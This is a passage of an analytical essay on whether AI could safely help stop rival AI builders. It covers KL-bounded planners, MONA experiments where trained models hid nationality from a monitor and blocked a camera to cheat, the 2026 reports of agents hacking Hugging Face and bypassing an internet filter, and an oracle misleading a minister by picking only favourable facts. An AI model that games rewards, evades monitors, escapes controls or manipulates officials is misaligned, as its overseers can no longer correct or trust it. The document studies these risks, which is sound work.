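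Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that a capable planner could exploit this uncertainty. They study an ideal predictor that assigns a weight to every computer program that might describe how people act, initially favouring shorter programs. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it receives data on human behaviour.

A program that predicts people well can be altered by adding the instruction "once event E has happened, do whatever gets the most reward". No evidence can count against the altered program until E happens. The same is true of the altered models that keep Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent safe, but here it makes a planner dangerous. If the addition takes 30 bits to write, the predictor gives the altered program at least about a billionth of the original's weight. Once E happens, a planner can therefore maximise reward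 for the rest of its existence for a total penalty of about 30 bits, or 21 nats.

More data about people hardly helps. The simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex as more kinds of event occur, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows extraordinarily slowly. A plan to stop every rival AI builder would cause many simple new events, such as the first day when all of them have stopped.

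They looked for a milder version in Mixtral, an open language model from 2023. An AI teacher talked with a student played by Mixtral and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The teacher's total divergence from Mixtral's normal behaviour could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the base model, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the reward model gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came when the teacher first fell silent. After that, the base model assigned a high probability to continued silence, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher fell silent less reliably. Another language model compared transcripts and chose the original Mixtral over the 20-nat teacher 88.7 per cent of the time, and over the 10-nat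 teacher 84.7 per cent.

With a budget of 10 nats, a trained model can do every time what the base model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. Their evidence comes from three runs with each budget, after they discarded one run that had learned too little. The results support the claim that planners can exploit simple behaviour that a predictor hasn't ruled out, but they don't show that lethal plans are simple in the same sense.

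In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent as before in the 10-nat runs and more frequent in the 20-nat runs. A limit that looks strict when averaged over a long plan can therefore allow one decisive change near the beginning.

Quantilizers have the same weakness if their reference distribution comes from a language model. The average harm c in Taylor's bound then includes harm from plans that the model could produce but no person would write. Such plans might make up only one in a billion, but even in the most favourable case calculated earlier, c could be no higher than one in a billion.

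Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious predictor. It selects the models of people that are still reasonably plausible, by the same rule as Bengio and colleagues' filter, and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of those models gives it. If the true model is among them, a planner that stays close to this predictor must stay at least as close to real people, and it can't do anything that people would never do.

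These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the planner asks a person for help. In familiar situations the models agree, so the planner rarely asks. On the first day without rivals, the models might disagree about almost everything, and the people it asked wouldn't have been in that situation before either. When the paper appeared, no one knew how to compute such a predictor for a real language model. The paper also accepts that any method of avoiding "radically inhuman behavior" could limit what a superhuman planner achieves.

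### Rewarding one step at a time

The operators could instead let the planner do things that people wouldn't have thought of, as long as people can see why those things would help. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to train a model this way in *MONA*. Its senior author, Rohin Shah, defended understandable plans in his debate with Yudkowsky.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task also strengthens the earlier steps that led to it. The model can therefore learn early steps that set up a later reward in ways that nobody understands. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains the model to maximise only what each step earns immediately:

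reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing its results. The model can still learn long plans, but from the overseer's foresight instead of from results. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on three tasks.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for valid, correct tests and then for a program that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but so easy that almost any program would pass. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward, but its programs did better on thorough tests that it never saw.

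In the second, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only that summary. The researchers invented the data so that the right decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The ordinarily trained model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than anyone could without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing the finances of a Welsh applicant, whom it should accept, more favourably than the identical finances of an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

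In the third task, a gridworld, the agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, but an agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Agents trained to look far enough ahead learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, agents needed a longer horizon to do the job well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough to do the job well but too short for cheating.

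These results depend on how the overseer decides what to approve. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish each application and used the result as the approval. The summaries began to hide nationality again, because hiding it led to better results. *MONA* leaves open how far approval can depend on outcomes before the method's protection disappears, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) studies this question in the gridworld. It also explains why the method needs both a short horizon and approval. A short horizon alone doesn't prevent a trick that is rewarded immediately, and approval alone can fail if the agent plans many steps ahead to influence it.

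### Good plans that the overseer doesn't foresee

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that this move, known as Move 37, would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, since no human overseer would have approved it in advance. They think safety may require giving up such moves, but they don't recommend MONA for today's systems, whose mistakes people can usually still notice and correct.

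MONA could be a serious handicap for operators who need a plan that nobody has thought of. An overseer at the Admiralty who believed that 2,500 ships needed escorts every week would have disapproved of convoys. But the same overseer might have approved a proposal to count the ocean-going ships, and then approved convoys after seeing how few there were. MONA can reach a surprising plan if each step gives the overseer a reason to approve the next, but it cannot learn a plan that makes sense to the overseer only after it has worked.

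The model could also explain each step before the overseer judges it. This would help people approve more good steps, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it also gives the model more opportunity to persuade the overseer to approve a bad one. Another option is a stronger judge, such as a team of researchers or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. But in the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and bet on the summary without telling anyone why.

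An oracle can write an entire plan in a single answer, which MONA treats as one step, and MONA does nothing to prevent tricks within a step. The operators would therefore have to ask for one action at a time and judge each before seeing the next. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping every step well below the size that could do unacceptable harm by itself. That is possible for a plan made of meetings and draft laws, but a single emailed DNA sequence might be too large a step.

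### Extrapolating to plans that stop rivals

The failures in these experiments are better evidence about stronger systems than the successes are. If a small language model can hide a nationality from a monitor, a more capable one probably can too. But the good behaviour of a model trained with MONA in a test with two boxes and a camera doesn't show that overseers could recognise a dangerous step in a plan to stop companies and governments. Farquhar and colleagues' theorem that MONA gives a model no incentive to set up later rewards holds however capable the model is, but it covers only the incentives that this training creates. A model could still have acquired harmful aims in other ways.

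The tests also used tasks where good answers were fairly common. Phi-3-Mini often solves a school mathematics problem on its first try, whereas perhaps one human plan in a million would stop every rival. Huang and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every method of choosing among a base model's answers using an imperfect score. In the worst case, the method falls short of the ideal planner by at least:

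¼ × √(C × ε²)

If a share p of the reference plans would succeed, a planner that picks only from those successful plans, in proportion to their reference probabilities, has a coverage coefficient C of 1/p. If p is one in a million, C is a million and the shortfall is at least 250 × ε, where ε is the score's typical error on ordinary plans. Keeping the shortfall below 0.1 therefore requires ε to be below 0.0004.

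A very small number of mistakes would use up that allowance. Suppose the score is exactly right about every plan except one in a million, which would fail but is scored as a certain success. The typical error is 0.001, but these failures are as common as the real successes and get the same score, so the planner picks a failure half the time. If all the errors are of this kind, an ε of 0.0004 allows one such mistake in about six million plans. To be 95 per cent confident that mistakes are that rare, the operators would have to check the outcomes of about 19 million random plans without finding one.

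## Many modest plans carried out by people

Until now the operators have wanted a single plan that stops every rival. If Christiano (2022) is right, they should instead ask their oracle for help with many smaller jobs. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He thinks several ordinary improvements could greatly reduce the risk even if none is decisive, and that the search for one decisive act leads to unrealistic ideas about what AI companies should do.

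### Reducing the risk without a decisive act

According to Christiano, aligned AIs could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous an unaligned AI would be, and use up the "free energy" that such an AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. Free energy here means opportunities that nobody has taken yet, such as mispriced shares that an escaped AI might trade for profit or computers with unrepaired flaws that it might take over. If other AIs have already made those trades and repaired those flaws, the escaped AI has fewer ways to gain money and computers.

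He agrees with Yudkowsky that an AI catastrophe could look like an abrupt coup, and that persuading everyone not to build powerful AI would take a kind of international coordination that has often failed. In 2019 he thought humanity had even odds of rising to a new challenge with very large stakes, but the COVID pandemic lowered his confidence.

But Christiano thinks a decisive act is an even worse bet. To restrict powerful computers by force, an AI company would need enough power to dictate a new world order, so governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Yudkowsky himself thinks that building an AI strong enough to do this would probably destroy the world. Christiano admits that winning the same restrictions through ordinary politics would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

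That comparison leaves out the possibility that the policy is adopted and people still die. Suppose strict limits on computing power have a 10 per cent chance of being adopted, and would be enough to prevent this half the time. The political route then offers a 5 per cent chance of survival, which is better than a decisive act with a 1 per cent chance. If the limits would be enough only one time in 20, the political route offers 0.5 per cent and the decisive act is better. Christiano's argument therefore depends on how likely a policy is to work once adopted, as well as on how likely it is to be adopted.

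### How planning a decisive act affects rivals

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that merely intending to carry out a pivotal act does harm. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he imagines a group that plans to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. His examples include hacking, tiny robots that destroy hardware, threats, and "social sabotage", in which an AI generates media campaigns to shut down competitors by legal means.

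Such a group has to hire people who will accept a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Other institutions won't want to work with it, and as it grows its members will start to distrust each other. Once it has a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. Employees also change jobs, so rivals will probably hear about the plan. Those rivals will fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and take more risks to get to AGI first.

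This effect could be large. In the earlier model with six rivals, the chance of avoiding a disaster for two years is 24 per cent. Suppose the operators spend a year preparing to shut down all six, and fear raises each rival's monthly chance of causing a disaster from 1 to 1.5 per cent. The chance of avoiding a disaster during that year falls from 48 to 34 per cent. Even if the plan itself harms nobody, it then needs a 55 per cent chance of working just to bring the two-year chance back to 24 per cent.

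Asking an oracle a question can be dangerous before anyone acts on the answer, because rivals may learn what the operators asked. Rivals will react very differently to a question about how to disable their computers than to a request for a draft treaty.

Critch thinks these plans rest on a bad inference. People reason that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the first group to build a safe one allows other projects to continue, one of those will eventually build an unsafe one. They conclude that the first group must destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepts the premises, except that he would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows". The conclusion then doesn't follow, because someone else could stop the other projects. A company will probably develop surprising abilities before it builds AGI. It can show them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and those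 outsiders can then help regulate AI.

One reader objected that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The people who favour a decisive act have mostly given up on convincing institutions such as the United Nations, so telling them that the United Nations should do the job doesn't help. The reader saw this as the main disagreement, which is an empirical one about how institutions respond to evidence.

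### Dividing the work among many institutions

Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch separated the result from the way people achieve it. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet is much more secure and a network of devices sends out electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Critch would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if many states and companies each built or installed a part. He argues that a process is safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once, and nobody has to fear that a single group is about to do so.

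Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he talks about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that a vague plan easily sounds less frightening. Another reader thought a non-nuclear pulse device would still need an explosive warhead, which would make the immune system a network of missiles. Somebody would have to decide whether to fire one into China or Russia in response to an alarm that might be false.

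These objections to the example are fair, and Critch admitted that it needed many more details. Dividing a job among many countries gives more people the chance to refuse, but the total effect is as large as before. Each step of such a plan can be familiar and understandable, but the plan as a whole can't be low-impact if it stops every rival. That may not matter much for a treaty, because people restrict an AI's impact mainly to avoid effects that nobody chose, and governments have usually argued about a treaty's main effect for years before signing it.

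### Is extra time enough?

Yudkowsky's other answer, from the MIRI essay, is that restraint only gives people more time. They would have to use that time to learn how to control AI.

Christiano thinks AIs will generate ideas, find problems with them and suggest changes well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, he expects them to speed up alignment research greatly too.

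Suppose that at today's pace dangerous AI is four years away and a reliable way to control it is ten years away. People then need a delay of six years. If AI makes both kinds of research k times as fast, the delay they need is:

delay = (10 − 4) / k

If k is 6, dangerous AI arrives after eight months and the means of controlling it after 20, so delaying dangerous AI by one year is enough. AI that speeds up all research equally can't by itself make the means of control arrive first, but it could cut the necessary pause from a hopeless six years to one, which governments might accept. Combining a pause agreement with faster research could therefore succeed even though either would fail alone.

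The pause would have to permit AIs good enough to do alignment research but forbid much stronger ones. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* identifies this as a difficulty for plans that use AI to build defences against misaligned AI. The commenter suggests that once a system can do research on its own, a jump to superintelligence may follow unless somebody interrupts it.

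### Agreements with verification

An agreement might limit the largest training runs and let inspectors visit data centres. Officials can understand these steps, which are familiar from arms control. These measures could stop rival AI builders if nearly every country with enough chips took part, the inspectors caught cheats, and governments acted on what the inspectors found.

The chance of catching a cheat depends on how long the cheating takes. If inspectors visit a random tenth of all data centres each month, they have a 47 per cent chance of visiting a particular one during a six-month training run. If they visit a quarter each month, the chance rises to 82 per cent, but if better algorithms then cut the run to two months, the chance falls to 44 per cent. These visits also can't catch cheating in data centres that the inspectors don't know about.

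An oracle could help draft the treaty and design the inspections, and experts could check both. Doing this early would be useful. One reader of Critch's first essay pointed out that a shock like COVID may change politicians' priorities, even though it doesn't make them smarter. A group that already had vaccine factories and emergency trial designs when the pandemic began would have found it much easier to get quick approval.

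AI companies had a shock of their own in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking abilities, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

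These pauses show that leading companies will sometimes stop valuable work without being legally required to, but not that they fixed the problem. In 2021 Yudkowsky told Shah that if an AI was visibly trying to manipulate people, he expected the company to recognise the warning sign but be able to remove only the symptom. Meanwhile, AGI would become easier for everyone else to build. On 20 September 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a broader pause, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This is the pattern Yudkowsky feared, although a company that stops again after a second failure still has a chance to learn from it.

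Companies can also withdraw their own limits. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Under such a policy, a company in a close race can continue when a pause might matter most.

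Employees called for a collective slowdown in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did the same in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

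Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. An auditor could find that a company was breaking its own rules, but nobody could use the accord to make the company stop.

### What the United States and China agreed

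A treaty to stop rival builders would need both the United States and China. In September 2026, their presidents agreed on a way for their governments to contact each other about AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

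Before the presidents met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would help with verification later, since inspectors need to agree on what makes a model dangerous.

After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that he also said AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. This agreement concerns how armies use AI, so a company could comply fully and still train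 an AI that nobody could control.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement, but doesn't specify the guardrails or who would enforce them. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes Trump telling other leaders on the same day that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (superintelligence, his term for AI). Any agreement to limit training would have to overcome his opposition.

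Just before the summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. This was the only measure with legal force, and it was not part of any agreement. Officials understand export controls, which can slow rivals who need the chips but don't slow American companies. The tightened restrictions also caused fresh friction at the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and may encourage the racing that Critch warned about.

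By late November 2026, evidence of danger had led to pauses, promises and meetings within a few months, but not to an enforceable limit on training that covered all the leading companies. This gives some support to Critch's view that outsiders respond to demonstrations. But operators who expected a rival to build a lethal AI within a year could not have relied on that response.

### Better defences

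Repairing software is a very modest plan. Programmers have done it for decades, they can test each repair, and most repairs affect only one product. If an oracle found flaws faster than attackers did, repairing them could use up a good deal of Christiano's free energy.

Commenters on Critch's second essay discussed at length how far this can go. Yudkowsky asked whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AIs would rewrite everything to resist even attacks like Rowhammer, in which a program reads memory so intensively that it changes nearby data. One reader answered that engineers can already build systems that are practically impossible to hack. Such a system runs only fixed code, has very few outside connections, and uses three computers that compare their results, so an attacker would have to cause the same error in all three at once.

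Another reader replied that a system for detecting rogue AIs can't be built this way. It has to examine data from many unsafe computers, and its owners have to update it as AIs change, so an attacker has many ways in. Both readers seem to be right, but each about a different kind of system. Engineers could protect the controls of a power station much better than a monitor of the whole internet.

Defences of the first kind are worth having whatever the rivals do. They remove some easy routes to catastrophe and may give people more time to notice an attack. But they don't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, and an AI that persuades people to act for it doesn't need to break into a computer. Attackers could also use the oracle's list of flaws, at least until programmers everywhere had installed the repairs.

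### Alignment research done by AI

Research assistance looks like the best job for a cautious oracle, because scientists can check small results before they build on them. Christiano expects early AIs to learn smaller tasks with quick feedback and combine them to carry out large technical projects, working in large collaborations that at first include many humans. Even if such a project consists mostly of familiar steps, its results may be unfamiliar and may have a large effect once companies use them.

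Yudkowsky thinks research that makes a real difference can't be safe in this way. He told Shah that asking for an AI that is weak enough to be safe but can still do a world-saving job is like asking for "nonwet water", and that AI alignment research is an extreme example of such a job.

Part of the disagreement is about what researchers can learn before they build the first AI that could kill everyone. Christiano accepts that they have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that earlier experiments and failures teach them nothing about it. He complains that Yudkowsky often blurs the two claims. Shah had suspected that the second claim explained Yudkowsky's confidence. Yudkowsky answered that early failures do teach something. He gave the example of researchers at Dartmouth who failed to produce strong AI over a summer in the 1950s. They learned that the problem was harder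 than they had hoped, but not enough to solve it a year or two later.

AIs were doing a good deal of research by 2026. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

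Open-ended questions were harder. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind that work rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, but they suggest that engineering was no longer the main obstacle and that people still had to judge whether a result answered the question. That judgement is especially hard in alignment research, because an experiment can appear to work and still fail on a stronger AI.

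This evidence partly supports Christiano. As he predicted, AIs became useful for research without first causing a global catastrophe. But some of the agents that could help could also break into other companies' computers, so AIs may be both useful and harmless for only a short time. Companies also used much of the help to make AI more powerful. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

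Even a complete solution to alignment would protect people only if rival AI builders used it. Christiano warns that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so the market won't force them to solve it. If the method is slow or expensive, someone will have to persuade the rivals to use it or governments to require it.

### Persuading governments

Suppose the operators ask the oracle what to tell a minister. Every sentence it suggests may be true, familiar and clear to her. If this advice leads her to close a country's data centres, it has an enormous effect, which the oracle may have chosen long before she decided on it.

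Later systems are much more persuasive than the GPT-4 that Yudkowsky imagined arguing on Twitter. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AIs were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A government decision is harder to influence than a donation, since ministers have advisers and opponents who will attack a bad argument. But an AI could persuade the advisers too, and they may ask the same AI for its opinion.

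An oracle can mislead without lying. Suppose 200 facts bear on a treaty, half in favour and half against, and each should raise or lower a reader's odds that the treaty is wise by a factor of 1.2. An undecided minister who read them all would still be undecided. If the oracle shows her only 20 favourable facts and she treats them as a fair sample, her odds rise by a factor of 1.2²⁰, or about 38, which makes her 97 per cent sure that the treaty is wise.

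She could ask a second AI for the 20 best facts on the other side. That would restore the balance if both AIs were equally good at choosing facts and she gave them equal time. It wouldn't help if both had learned to favour the same conclusion.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how soon this problem arises. Yudkowsky expects any AI that can perform a pivotal act to also be very good at manipulating people. Christiano thinks AIs could become superhuman at research and persuasion around the same time, and that either could come first. He leans very weakly towards research coming first, because evolution didn't prepare humans for it and companies will train AIs to do it. The results from Hackenburg and Kirgis suggest that persuasion came first, but AIs were also producing original mathematics by then, so the order seems to depend on the kind of research.

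Critch counts an automated media campaign to shut down competitors by legal means as a form of force. By that standard, operators who used an oracle to win over a whole country would be attempting a pivotal act, even if every step was lawful and a parliament voted for the result. Rivals would have reason to fear them and start campaigns of their own.

If the oracle argues no better than people do, governments have already heard its arguments and mostly haven't acted. If it can persuade officials of almost anything, their agreement is no longer evidence that the plan is good. The oracle could be more useful by helping people discover something new, such as an experiment in which a rival's method of controlling its AI fails. The government's own scientists could repeat the experiment and write the report, and the rival's engineers could try it too. The scientists should also choose some tests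 without the oracle's advice, because it could mislead them by suggesting only experiments that favour its conclusion.
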